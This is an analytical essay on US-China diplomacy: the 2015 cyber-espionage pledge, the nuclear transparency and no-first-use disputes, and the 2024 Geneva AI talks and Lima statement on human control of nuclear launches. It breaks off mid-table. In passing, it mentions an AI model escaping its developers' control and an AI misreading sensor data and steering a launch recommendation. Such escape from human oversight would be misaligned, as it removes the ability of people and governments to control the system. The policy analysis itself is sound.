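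Another indictment, from July 2020, alleged that two men hacked for their own profit with the help and "acquiescence" of state security officers in Guangdong. Their targets ranged from high technology to Covid-19 vaccines. Vanderlee thought this might violate the promise too, but noted that this is harder to argue because the men were freelancers. No court is likely to test such allegations while the defendants remain in China.

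The US Trade Representative (USTR) made the broadest accusation in March 2018. After an investigation that began the previous August, it found that China was conducting and supporting break-ins to American companies' computer networks. Asia Times listed this among four unfair practices that Trump used to justify tariffs. The presidential memorandum in the Federal Register (2018) said the theft supported China's scientific and economic development and its military modernisation. The 2015 promise did not cover theft for military purposes, so a finding that combined these aims could not by itself show that China had broken the promise.

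USTR repeated the charge in November, saying cyber theft had increased "in frequency and sophistication" (FreightWaves, *USTR*). Part of its evidence was a security company's finding that attacks on manufacturers had risen sharply, which does not establish who carried them out or why. USTR also needed a finding of unfair conduct to defend the tariffs. Other parts of the US government were less definite. In July 2018 the State Department said it was still "monitoring" China's adherence (Mitchell 2018, *State Dept. 'monitoring China's adherence' to '15 agreement on espionage*).

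China has consistently denied such accusations. In 2013, when Mandiant traced years of theft from companies to a PLA unit, the foreign ministry called the charge irresponsible and unprofessional. After the 2014 indictments, the state-run *Global Times* said Snowden's leaks had exposed American "hypocrisy and arrogance". Most recently, Chinese officials and media disputed an August 2026 congressional report on intrusions into American telecoms networks, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Beijing Contests House Salt Typhoon Report as Congress Weighs a Wider Cleanup*. Spying on telephone networks would mostly fall outside the 2015 promise.

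### Did the promise change anything?

The agreement at most deepened or prolonged a decline that had begun a year earlier. One view is that it worked for about a year or two. FDD (2022), a Washington think tank critical of Beijing, describes a dip after the summit and a resurgence from 2017. The low figures of early 2016 fit this view, and some Chinese experts took the new distinction between business and political intelligence seriously. One said in China Daily's *China, US take aim at cybercrime* (2016) that the two countries would handle the two kinds differently.

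American pressure could have caused the decline even without the promise. Activity began to fall just after the May 2014 indictments, and John Carlin, who oversaw the Justice Department's work on economic espionage, was still talking about them two years later, according to MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks*. Vanderlee's evidence partly supports this explanation. Two groups appeared to stop operating after Americans exposed or indicted them in 2014 and 2017, but later indictments had less effect. One group paused for about two years after 2018 and then returned, and another was active again within a year of its members' indictment in September 2020.

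A less encouraging explanation is that hackers who were harder to catch took over the theft. Vanderlee described Chinese hackers as stealthier since 2016, and said that groups linked to the Ministry of State Security were more likely than the PLA's to target the United States. Some broke into companies that manage other firms' computer systems and used that access to reach those firms. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission reached a similar conclusion in *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022), but it had heard her testimony, so the two sources are not independent.

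This probably explains the later years better than the original decline. Most of the decline came before the improvement in technique that Vanderlee described, which began in 2016. After several more years of investigations, she still believed that Chinese activity had dropped by at least half between 2013 and 2016. If the same number of break-ins had continued unnoticed, investigators should have found many of them afterwards.

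Some theft may have shifted from hacking to recruiting insiders, which would do the same damage without breaking the agreement. According to one American indictment, a Chinese group hacked several companies for aircraft engine technology between 2010 and 2015. Another alleges that an insider at an American aerospace company helped steal turbine technology from 2016 to 2018, with Chinese government support. Two cases cannot show that one method replaced the other, but ITIF's *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (2025) also treats insider theft as central to the problem.

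China's domestic reforms fit the timing best. Xi's anti-corruption campaign was under way by 2013, and Mandiant dates the main restructuring of military and civilian intelligence to 2014–2016. Such an upheaval would disrupt operations until the new organisations had settled in, and hacking does seem to have picked up again from 2017. This resurgence came before the tariffs, so the trade war cannot have started it. But the indictments and the reforms happened at nearly the same time, and FireEye's data cannot separate their effects. Its analysts credited both, along with public exposure of the hacking. They saw no sign of the coordinated change of behaviour across the groups that should have appeared if Xi had ordered every hacker to stop in September 2015.

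### Proving intent

To show that China had broken the promise, an American official would have to establish five things:

1. Somebody entered a company's network.
2. Files left it.
3. The Chinese government did this or knowingly supported it.
4. A competing company received the files.
5. The government meant to give that company an advantage.

A security company can often establish the first point and sometimes the second, unless the intruder has deleted the logs. Intelligence agencies may be able to establish the third, but publishing the proof could expose their sources. The evidence for the last two is inside China. The navigation data in FireEye's list could have guided a missile or improved a commercial product, and the company's analysts said they could not classify such a theft without seeing how the data was used. Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat, says neither government trusts the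 other to judge intent.

A promise not to break into private companies at all would have been easier to check, because nobody would have needed to know the purpose of a break-in. But the United States would have had to stop entering the networks of companies like Huawei, and it is hard to imagine any president agreeing to that. The clause about intent made the deal acceptable to both governments but also let each deny breaking it. A rule against copying American AI models would have the same weakness if it depended on why they were copied.

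The duty to answer requests was easier to check. Each government could count how many requests it had sent, how many the other had answered and how long the answers took, without having to prove motives. The dialogue had a "status report" on cases for this purpose, but neither government appears to have published one.

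## Nuclear arms control talks: transparency against no-first-use

The cyber theft agreement rested on a promise about intent that nobody could check. In nuclear arms control, China wants to start with a similar promise, a pledge by the other nuclear powers never to use nuclear weapons first. The United States wants China to disclose what weapons it has and is building, give notice of missile tests, and discuss numbers. The two governments did not hold talks on the subject until November 2023, and they met only once.

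China has far fewer nuclear warheads than Russia or the United States. A Stockholm research institute estimated that in January 2026 Russia had about 5,420, the United States 5,042 and China 620, according to AMAC's *Trump, Xi, Putin Hold First Nuclear Summit Amid Global Tensions* (2026). The Russian and American totals include retired weapons awaiting dismantlement. China's total is rising, and the Pentagon thinks China may have 1,000 usable warheads by 2030.

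### The case for openness

The American argument for transparency is that military planners who lack facts prepare for the worst. In 2021, independent researchers found from satellite pictures that China was building hundreds of missile silos in its north-west. China did not explain them. American planners could not tell whether all the silos would hold missiles or many would stand empty as decoys, so the cautious course was to plan for full ones. *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Pentagon now believes about 100 of them hold missiles. On this view, secrecy makes China less safe too, because a country that arms against the worst case builds more than it needs, and its rival then has to respond.

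Advance notice of missile launches guards against mistaking a test or a satellite launch for an attack. When sensors detect a launch, officers have minutes to decide which it is, and a message sent the day before removes most of the doubt. China may soon need such messages more than it used to. The Pentagon says China is working towards firing its missiles on warning, before incoming warheads land, though Liang notes that China itself acknowledges only improving its early warning and rapid response. A government that fires on warning might start a war because of a false alarm, a risk it avoids if it waits out an attack before replying.

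### The case for a pledge

The same facts can be dangerous for the smaller force. Suppose a country has 100 missiles, and a stronger rival can destroy nine out of ten of those it can find. If the rival finds them all, 10 survive. If half stay hidden, 55 survive. If the rival's missile defences can then stop 10, none would get through in the first case and 45 would in the second. A country with 1,000 missiles would keep 100 even if its rival found every one, so it can safely be much more open.

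American officials could fairly reply that they are asking for totals and test notices, not locations. But a total still helps an attacker by showing how many missiles it has yet to find. Missile defence makes China more anxious about this. In its 2025 white paper on arms control, China condemned Golden Dome, the missile shield that Trump wants to build.

Since its first nuclear test, on 16 October 1964, China has pledged never to use nuclear weapons first. Its officials argue that a country's intentions matter more than the number of weapons it has. If two governments believed each other's no-first-use pledges, neither would have a reason to strike early in a crisis for fear that the other was about to. A state that plans only to retaliate also needs fewer weapons and can keep them at lower readiness. The United States has far more warheads than China and keeps the option of using them first,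 so Beijing sees US requests for transparency as requests for information that would help the United States target Chinese weapons.

American officials have two main objections to a no-first-use pledge. The first is that allies such as Japan and South Korea rely on the threat that the United States might use nuclear weapons to stop a conventional attack, and without it they might build nuclear weapons of their own. China rejects that argument, as Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment observed in the Arms Control Association's *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper*. The Biden administration reviewed no-first-use in 2022 and decided that the risk was too great. The second objection is that a country can make the pledge and still plan to use nuclear weapons first. The Soviet Union made one in 1982, but Warsaw Pact documents that emerged after the Cold War showed its forces planning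 for early nuclear use.

In *Why a substantive and verifiable no-first-use treaty for nuclear weapons is possible* (2024), Li Bin, a Chinese arms control specialist, tries to answer the second objection. He argues that verifying a treaty means detecting violations, and that nobody would miss a nuclear explosion. He concedes that the hard part is getting warning that a state is about to violate the treaty. To make this easier, he would ban weapons suited to the battlefield, such as nuclear landmines and neutron bombs, and count any official threat of first use as a violation. The ban on threats is the better idea, because anyone could check daily whether governments were keeping it. Neither country is known to deploy the weapons he would ban, so they are easier to give up than low-yield warheads, which he leaves for the parties to discuss.

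Each government asks first for something that would require it to give up little. The United States asks for transparency. It has already published the size of its own stockpile several times, and it could retaliate even if China knew a good deal about its forces. China asks for a no-first-use pledge, which it made itself sixty years ago. Both governments may be sincere in their arguments.

### One meeting in Washington

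On 6 November 2023 Sun Xiaobo, head of the arms control department at China's foreign ministry, met US assistant secretary of state Mallory Stewart in Washington for the first such talks in nearly five years. *China, U.S. Hold Rare Arms Control Talks* (Kuramitsu, 2023) reports that the American readout stressed Chinese nuclear transparency and practical steps to reduce nuclear and space risks. The Chinese readout, *China and the United States Hold Consultations on Arms Control and Non-proliferation* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2023), lists the Non-Proliferation Treaty, cooperation among the five recognised nuclear powers, export controls, and the biological and chemical weapons conventions. Nearly all of these topics are multilateral, and the readout includes nothing about China's own arsenal beyond a general reference to its "position and policy".

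The Americans proposed notice of missile launches, a crisis hotline, and arrangements to keep the two countries' activities in space from interfering with each other. None of these required China to reveal how many warheads it had. The next day a senior American official told Reuters that the United States had not learned anything new. In February 2024 Stewart said there had not been much progress but that nobody should have expected it from a first meeting after so many years, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, U.S. Restore Military Communications*.

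Bonnie Jenkins, the under secretary of state for arms control, told senators that by May China had neither given a substantive reply to the three proposals nor agreed to a second meeting. When a senator asked about China's no-first-use proposal at the same hearing, she said she knew of it but that several agencies would have to consider it, and that she had questions about how such a policy fitted with China's build-up. *China Silent on U.S. Risk Reduction Proposals* (Liang and Kuramitsu, 2024) reports both statements. Six months after the talks, each government was waiting for the other to respond to its proposals.

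Neither delegation could have granted what the other wanted. Sun's department has no authority over the missile force, which would have to supply the information for any launch notice. Stewart could not have offered a no-first-use pledge, since that would take a presidential decision and long arguments with the Pentagon and allies. Launch notices were probably the easiest of these requests to meet, since China already sends them to Russia.

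### The suspension of July 2024

On 17 July 2024 the Chinese foreign ministry said it was holding off on further talks. Its spokesman Lin Jian said repeated arms sales to Taiwan had "seriously compromised the political atmosphere", according to DW's *China halts US nuclear arms talks over Taiwan weapons sales* (2024). The State Department replied that linking the talks to the arms sales undermined strategic stability.

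*China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales* (Liang, 2024) lists four government-run arms sales to Taiwan that the United States had approved since the November meeting, worth $300 million, $75 million, $300 million and $360 million. Congress had also voted $2 billion in military financing. China therefore had a real grievance, but it does not fully explain China's refusal to continue the nuclear talks. China had already turned down a second meeting by mid-May, before the last two sales. It also kept other channels open that spring and summer. Chinese officials discussed AI with Americans in Geneva in May, and the two countries' defence ministers met in Singapore at the end of that month. If Taiwan had been the whole reason, those contacts should have suffered too.

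Gregory Kulacki of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American group that favours arms reductions, thinks the Chinese had broader complaints. Kulacki (2024) argues in *China Suspended Nuclear Arms Control Talks With the US* that the delegation had seen no sign that Washington would stop treating China as a strategic competitor. He also points to a private meeting of experts in Shanghai in March 2024, where the Chinese side was led by Hu Side, who had tried to revive the nuclear laboratory exchange twenty years earlier. The Chinese experts said their country would not use nuclear weapons first even in a war over Taiwan, but one long-standing participant came away saying he had "lost heart". Kulacki thinks it highly likely that such opinions reached the leadership and influenced its decision, though he cites no document.

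Zhao (2024), in *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy*, reports that Chinese officials consistently say the two countries should stabilise their political relationship before taking on nuclear issues. American officials tend to reason that a bad relationship makes nuclear talks more urgent. Taiwan probably triggered the suspension, and China had little to lose by suspending the talks because they offered nothing it wanted.

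Within a week China was promoting its own proposal. It had submitted a paper to a committee preparing the next review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the foreign ministry published the text on 23 July. In *No-first-use of Nuclear Weapons Initiative* (2024), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Beijing invites the five recognised nuclear powers to sign a treaty or, failing that, issue a political statement. Under the draft treaty:

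- no party would use nuclear weapons first against another party, at any time or in any circumstances;
- the parties would support a further treaty protecting states without nuclear weapons;
- a party could withdraw if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests;
- the treaty would last indefinitely, and nobody could attach reservations.

The draft contains no inspections, data exchange or notifications, and none of the measures Li had suggested a month earlier. Pacific Forum (2025), a research institute in Hawaii, was sceptical of its prospects. Still, the political statement on offer would not need a Senate vote, although allies would object to either version.

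The proposal also moved the discussion to a group where China has equal standing with four other powers and Taiwan is not on the agenda. But China had not ruled out making nuclear statements with the United States alone. That November, Xi and Biden agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, as Biden's national security adviser announced in the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024).

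### Why the smaller side will not freeze

China set out its position at length on 27 November 2025 in the State Council Information Office's *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), its first white paper on the subject in twenty years. The white paper gives no number of warheads and does not mention China's missile silos. It states that openness should be voluntary, should suit each country's conditions, and matters most where it concerns intentions and policies. It also objects to countries that create crises while calling for measures to reduce nuclear risk. *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control* (Rust, 2025) says that detailed transparency was never likely. *The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda* (Mokry, 2025) describes China as accepting openness and risk reduction selectively, on its own terms.

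China holds that the countries with the largest nuclear arsenals must first make deep cuts that are verifiable, irreversible and legally binding. The other nuclear powers would join "when conditions are ripe". China is thus asking the United States and Russia to accept inspections that it will not yet accept itself. American critics regard this as a way of avoiding negotiation, and their criticism has some merit because Beijing has never said how deep the cuts must be before it would join.

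Even so, the logic behind it is ordinary. A freeze at today's numbers would leave the United States with about eight times as many warheads as China, and China would have to let inspectors in to verify the freeze. The Soviet Union also refused to lock in a disadvantage. In 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, it rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy. It accepted limits on missiles in 1972, when it had roughly caught up. China denounced the partial test ban of 1963 and tested its first bomb the following year. It signed the comprehensive ban in September 1996, less than two months after completing the test series described earlier. Both governments accepted a limit once it no longer stopped them from doing something they badly wanted to do.

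### From the end of New START to Shenzhen

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026. Moscow had offered to keep the limits for another year, but Trump did not respond, according to Gulf Today's *Xi and Putin condemn America's irresponsible n-policy at summit* (2026). The end of the treaty made China's condition harder to meet, because the two larger powers no longer had even agreed limits to cut from.

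That same month Christopher Yeaw, the US assistant secretary for arms control, gave a UN-backed body in Geneva what he called newly declassified details of a secret Chinese nuclear test almost six years earlier. He called for more Chinese transparency, according to Tribune Chronicle's *US sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test* (2026). China says it has always honoured its moratorium on testing. In April Yeaw said the United States had given Russia and China detailed proposals on transparency, risk reduction and testing. Diplomats could not confirm that any written proposal existed, according to Davenport's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (2026).

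Trump said he had raised "denuclearization" with Xi in Beijing in May and received a very positive response. The Chinese foreign minister's account of the visit did not mention the subject. In 2024 the State Department had complained that China was tying nuclear talks to US arms sales to Taiwan. Trump was now openly using one such sale as leverage with Beijing, holding back a package worth $12 billion or $14 billion, depending on the account, and calling it "a very good negotiating chip".

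Trump, Xi and Putin held their first three-way meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Beforehand, the Chinese foreign ministry had called it unreasonable and unrealistic to ask China to join three-way disarmament negotiations, and had again suggested a no-first-use agreement, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Face à Trump et Poutine, Xi Jinping réclame la destruction totale* (2026). The leaders nevertheless agreed to "conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" and on stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. This dialogue is the only new nuclear commitment in the text carried by Global Times' *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). They also repeated the earlier statement that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought.

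The declaration's wording let each leader keep his position. Xi could accept a dialogue on risks without contradicting his ministry because it was not a disarmament negotiation, and Trump had brought China into a three-way nuclear process for the first time. The declaration contains neither the no-first-use pledge Beijing sought nor the data Washington sought, and it sets no timetable. *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* (Ozimek, 2026) notes that the three governments published versions that differed mainly in the order of the leaders and countries. Daryl Kimball, head of the Arms Control Association, said the meeting might at best begin a process leading to sustained talks (El Nuevo Día, *Trump, Xi y Putin mantienen inusuales conversaciones sobre riesgos nucleares*, 2026).

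Xi also proposed a crisis communication mechanism for the three powers, according to Kang in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*. It sounds much like the hotline that American officials offered in 2023 without getting an answer. The details may differ greatly, but Chinese officials may find the idea easier to support now that it comes from Xi, as they did with the 2014 maritime memoranda once they could trace that idea to him.

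### Does China refuse inspection?

China does not allow foreigners to inspect its nuclear weapons, but it accepts inspections in other areas, most extensively under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Each member declares the plants that make or use certain chemicals, and an international organisation in The Hague sends inspectors to the ones it chooses. According to the State Council Information Office, China had received 701 inspections by the end of 2024, more than any other country, and 508 of them were at civilian industrial plants. China passed laws to carry out the convention and set up a joint body of ministries to manage it, so its political system can evidently build an institution to receive foreign inspectors when the leadership wants one.

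Inspecting declared plants cannot prove that a country has no undeclared ones. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows a member to demand a search of a suspicious site in another country, but no government has ever done so. The US State Department has said it cannot certify that China meets all its obligations, because of concerns about research on toxins and drug-like agents. American law lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and forbids inspectors to take samples out of the country.

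The usual positions are reversed for biological weapons. China says it wants a binding agreement with effective verification. The United States rejected a draft of one in 2001, partly because inspections might expose company secrets and its defensive research.

China's safeguards arrangements with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) require less. As a recognised nuclear power, China does not have to accept safeguards, but under a voluntary agreement in force since 1989 it offers a list of civilian facilities and the agency picks some to inspect. In 2002 it became the first of the five nuclear powers to bring an additional protocol into force, though this mainly covers its nuclear dealings with other countries. Neither agreement covers military sites. China also reported its stock of civilian plutonium to the agency each year, but stopped after giving the figure for the end of 2016,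 which makes it harder for outsiders to judge how much material it could turn into weapons.

China and Russia have notified each other of certain ballistic missile and space launches under an agreement they signed in 2009 and extended in 2020. China also told several governments before it fired an intercontinental missile into the Pacific in September 2024, its first such test in more than forty years. The Pentagon confirmed that it had received some notice and called this a step in the right direction. Japan's government said that China had not told it about a missile. The warning avoided a scare and revealed little, since American sensors would have detected the launch anyway. In December 2024, China fired several missiles in quick succession, apparently to show that it could launch many silo-based missiles at once. The public learned of these launches when the Pentagon disclosed them a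 year later.

| Arrangement | Terms | What it reveals about China's nuclear force |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons inspections | A treaty with the same duties for nearly every state | Nothing |
| IAEA safeguards | China lists civilian sites and the agency chooses among them | Nothing about weapons |
| Launch notices to Russia | Both countries give notice | When some tests will take place |
| Notice of the 2024 Pacific test | China's own decision | The timing and rough target area of one test |

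Equal treatment helps, and a multilateral body makes it easier for China to present an inspection as a common duty instead of a concession to Washington. Neither is essential, though, because the arrangement with Russia is bilateral and China alone decided to give the Pacific notice. All four measures are narrow and leave the nuclear deterrent almost untouched. This suggests that interests explain China's choices better than culture does, since a tradition of secrecy that ruled out inspectors in principle would have kept them out of hundreds of chemical plants.

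The Russian agreement also suggests what China could offer the United States immediately without revealing anything more about its missiles. The differences between the two cases are mostly political. China does not expect to fight Russia over Taiwan, and it would lose a means of protest if it owed Washington routine notices that it could not easily stop.

### If the technology is AI

Judging by the nuclear talks, a government that believes it is behind in AI would refuse a deal that locked in the gap. Beijing would see a limit on the computing power used to train models as like the nuclear freeze it rejects if American companies had already reached that limit and Chinese companies had not. American export controls on chips would make the limit look worse. Chinese officials already object to "deliberately created sci-tech barriers" in the white paper's passage on military AI. Beijing might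 accept a duty to report one kind of event if it applied equally to both sides and revealed little about their best systems.

AI differs from nuclear weapons in several ways that weaken the comparison. Disclosing a model's test scores does not give an attacker a means of attack comparable to knowing a missile's location, which can allow the missile to be destroyed. The main risk of disclosure in AI is that it helps others copy or catch up, so the leader may have more to hide than the follower. Many Chinese companies let anyone download their models, whereas China's missile force keeps its designs secret. Companies also hold most of the relevant information, so a government may not know what it would be disclosing.

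A country with a small nuclear force that can certainly retaliate gains little from matching its rival's total, and China has lived with a much smaller arsenal for sixty years. Nobody knows of an equivalent level of AI capability at which a government could stop worrying about being second. But countries' relative positions can change faster in AI. The Soviet Union needed more than two decades after 1946 to reach the point where it accepted limits, while a gap of a few months between AI models might close during a single negotiation. Beijing could then become more willing to discuss limits just as Washington lost interest in them.

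A pledge about intentions would also do less to reduce the risks of AI than those of nuclear weapons. No-first-use covers a leader's deliberate decision. But an AI model that escapes its developers' control, or that a criminal uses to attack a power grid, can do harm without any government having decided to cause it, and a pledge would not warn the other side that this had happened.

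## The Geneva talks and the Lima statement on nuclear weapons, 2024

In 2024 the United States and China tried two approaches to the dangers of AI. In May their officials spent a day in Geneva discussing AI in general, but the talks did not lead to a second meeting. In November their presidents met in Lima and agreed on one sentence about AI and nuclear weapons.

### From Woodside to Geneva

Both efforts go back to 15 November 2023, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met at Woodside, California, and agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI. According to the American readout, archived by The American Presidency Project, the talks were meant to "address the risks of advanced AI systems and improve AI safety". Xinhua's *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023) gave no purpose. The Carnegie Endowment noted at the time that the Chinese statement was vaguer and that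 the form and substance of the talks remained unclear. The vagueness made it easy for both presidents to agree, but it meant their officials only found out later that the two sides wanted to discuss different things.

The Biden administration had also hoped for a promise at Woodside to keep AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons, but China did not agree. Experts had expected this to be easy before the summit. "Even the craziest dictator can probably agree," Joe Wang, a former National Security Council official, said in Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023). According to Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon*, the two governments did not even set up formal discussions on the subject. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, was to keep raising it with Wang Yi, China's senior diplomat.

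The AI talks took six months to arrange. US secretary of state Antony Blinken and Wang finalized the arrangements in Beijing in April 2024, according to BusinessLIVE's *US, China to discuss AI risks* (2024). NDTV's *US Urges China, Russia To Declare Only Humans, Not AI, Control Nuclear* reports that shortly before the talks, Paul Dean, a State Department official, publicly invited China and Russia to match American, British and French statements that humans would keep full control of nuclear weapons.

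### Who went to Geneva, and what they wanted to discuss

About nine officials from each side met on 14 May 2024, according to The Japan Times (2024). Tarun Chhabra, who handled technology at the National Security Council, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology, led the Americans. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese.

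American accounts usually blame the poor result on the choice of delegates. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, writes that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. Brookings gives a similar account. The official lists of participants only partly support this. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) lists the science ministry, the industry ministry, the planning commission and the Cyberspace Administration as part of the Chinese delegation. Two policy officials led the American delegation, which Asia Society describes as diplomats and generalists. Neither list names the other delegates, so outsiders cannot tell how many of them understood how an AI model is tested.

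The delegations' leaders differed more clearly. Chhabra and Center worked on technology, while Yang was responsible for China's whole relationship with the United States. He could therefore be expected to raise the main technology dispute in that relationship, the American limits on chips.

The two governments had announced different agendas. American officials said the talks would cover risk and safety, with an emphasis on advanced systems, and would produce no particular "deliverables", according to Nextgov's *US, China to meet on AI risks* (2024). They also ruled out joint research and any negotiation over "technology protection policies", which include export controls, according to Axios' *U.S. kicks off AI safety talks with China* (2024). The Chinese foreign ministry's agenda was technological risks, global governance and "other issues of respective concern", according to Xinhua's *China,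 U.S. to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024). That last phrase allowed Yang to complain about export controls even though the Americans refused to negotiate them.

*China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (China-US Focus, 2024) reports that the Chinese delegates at the talks tried to reverse the limits on technology and proposed joint research projects. The Americans had publicly ruled out both the day before. Singer says the United States also rejected "chips for safety", a trade in which it would ease chip controls in return for Chinese safety measures.

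The readouts show that the two sides had little common ground. The White House wanted AI to be "safe, secure, and trustworthy" and said it had raised concerns about misuse, "including by the PRC", but its readout does not mention export controls. Yang's own department published the Chinese readout, which is the closest available source to a Chinese participant's account. In the translation by the newsletter Geopolitechs, China wanted AI to be "beneficial, safe, and fair", wanted the United Nations to lead on global rules, and protested against American "restrictions and pressure". The Chinese readout does not mention misuse. "Fair" probably mattered most to Beijing, because it implies that a country should not be denied the means to develop the technology.

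Each side could therefore blame the other for changing the subject. Chinese experts quoted in Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024) said that China was open to cooperation but American "hegemony" undermined it. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Sullivan (2026) concedes that Geneva produced no significant results, but says the two sides identified critical risks, which he does not name, that needed more work.

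The Japan Times reported that both delegations in Geneva stressed a shared wish to prevent a nuclear war triggered by a computer. But according to a paraphrase in The Washington Times (2024), Chhabra told a conference at the Council on Foreign Relations in June that China had not accepted the American position on keeping autonomous systems away from launch decisions. The reports could both be right, since Chinese officials could fear such a war and still decline to make a promise about it. The list of participants included nobody from either country's defence ministry, so Yang's delegation could hardly have made a promise on behalf of China's nuclear forces. The absence of the two militaries also casts doubt on Brookings' statement that the meeting focused on military uses of AI.

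### Why no second round followed

In late August 2024 Sullivan met Wang near Beijing. The Chinese foreign ministry's *Wang Yi and U.S. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan Hold Strategic Communication* (2024) records an agreement to hold a second round of AI talks "at an appropriate time" and, in the same sentence, promises a call between theatre commanders. The White House's *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's Meeting* (2024) mentions only "next steps" on AI, though Sullivan told reporters afterwards that the two sides were working towards another round (White House, *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan in Press Conference*, 2024). The commanders spoke in September, but the AI officials did not meet again under Biden.

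Neither government seems to have explained this publicly. The quarrel over Taiwan, which China gave as its reason for suspending nuclear talks that July, is not a good explanation, because China agreed to more AI talks a month later.

The dispute over the agenda is a more likely explanation. At the August meeting Wang demanded that the United States end its "suppression" of Chinese technology and respect the Chinese people's "legitimate right to development". Chhabra had already said in June that the AI talks were "not a venue" for negotiating technology protection. A second round would have repeated the first unless one side gave way. In December the United States tightened its chip controls again. Chhabra also described the talks as a way to have a channel open "if and when that becomes useful and needed", which suggests that Washington was in no hurry.

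Time was also short. The American election was ten weeks after Sullivan's visit, and Chinese officials had little reason to start technical work with people who might soon leave office. A week after Geneva, Manoj Harjani of RSIS, a Singapore research institute, had warned in *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024) that a Trump administration might suspend the talks. He suggested that the two governments concentrate on human control of nuclear weapons, as they later did.

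### The sentence agreed in Lima

Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, eleven days after Donald Trump won the election. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Dawn reported that the official Chinese summary contained the same point. After the Geneva talks, by contrast, each government had published mainly its own position.

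The next sentence of the American readout is about military AI in general. The leaders "stressed the need to consider carefully the potential risks" and to develop the technology in a "prudent and responsible manner". A government could judge almost any of its own military programmes to meet that standard.

Sullivan says the nuclear sentence took more than a year to negotiate. He writes that "there is no such thing as low-hanging fruit" with the Chinese government, because it is inherently sceptical of American proposals for reducing risk. He adds that Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, so agreeing to it would show that China differed from Russia. Sullivan negotiated the statement and has an interest in making it sound hard to get, but the record supports him. China did not agree at Woodside and, by Chhabra's account, did not agree in Geneva. In September 2024 it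 also declined to endorse a text on military AI from a summit in Seoul that included human control over nuclear weapons. When a reporter in Lima asked how China's position had moved since then, Sullivan replied, "We did not have this agreement at Woodside. We had this agreement today," according to the White House transcript. He did not explain what had changed.

Lawfare's article, written a year earlier, suggests that the American position may have been an obstacle. The United States had already promised in 2022 to keep humans in control, so it was offering China nothing new in return. People also tend to value a proposal less when a rival makes it, which psychologists call reactive devaluation. The United States had been cautious too. In November 2023 it removed a clause on nuclear weapons and human control from its own declaration on military AI so that the clause would not keep other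 governments from joining.

China may also have worried that the sentence would lead back to nuclear arms talks. In June 2024 Kurt Campbell, the deputy secretary of state, said that China was reluctant to hold any discussion that might suggest it would limit its nuclear build-up. Sullivan described the Lima agreement as a foundation for cooperation on both nuclear risk reduction and AI, so Chinese officials had some reason to suspect that Washington wanted to use AI to reopen the nuclear talks they had suspended.

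These explanations suggest that China's political system made the delay longer, though they don't require any special Chinese way of thinking. A foreign ministry official could discuss human control, but a public statement about launch decisions concerns the military, which answers to Xi.

### What the sentence leaves out

The Lima sentence covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. It is narrower than the promise the United States, Britain and France made in 2022, which was to keep human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" such decisions. The Seoul text that China declined to endorse used the broader wording, so the narrower wording may have helped make agreement possible, although neither the United States nor China has published the drafts.

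| Step towards a launch | What AI might do | Lima sentence | US, British and French promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Identify a missile in satellite data | Not covered | Human involvement in critical actions |
| Decision support | Recommend a response to the leader | Not covered | Human involvement in critical actions |
| Decision | Choose whether to launch | Human control | Human control |
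| Execution | Pass on orders or assign targets | Not clearly covered | Human involvement in critical actions |

Suppose an AI system mistakes a cloud formation for a salvo of incoming missiles. A second system recommends firing before they land, and the leader, who has ten minutes and no other source of information, approves. This would comply with the Lima statement because a human made the decision, even though the software had in effect started a nuclear war. The scenario matters more if China is moving towards launching its missiles on warning of an attack, as the Pentagon believes. American early warning also depends on software to sort satellite and radar data.

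The sentence also doesn't address the worry, raised by Chinese military writers, that AI could weaken China's nuclear forces. The Washington Times cites testimony to a congressional commission that AI could help a country track mobile missiles and submarines by processing large amounts of sensor data. A country that feared losing its missiles this way might put them on higher alert, even if both leaders kept full control of their launch decisions.

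The statement also does not define "human control" or provide a way to verify it. An inspector can count missiles, but could not tell by watching an officer at a console whether the officer was judging the computer's advice or merely approving it. To find out, the inspector would need to examine the software, the training and the time allowed for a decision, which are among each country's most closely guarded secrets. The two leaders did not set up a working group to discuss any of this.

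### Why Lima succeeded where Geneva did not

The comparison is a little unfair to the Geneva talks, because American officials had said beforehand that they did not expect an agreement. But both governments said they wanted a second meeting, and they failed to hold one.

| Question | Geneva | Lima |
|---|---|---|
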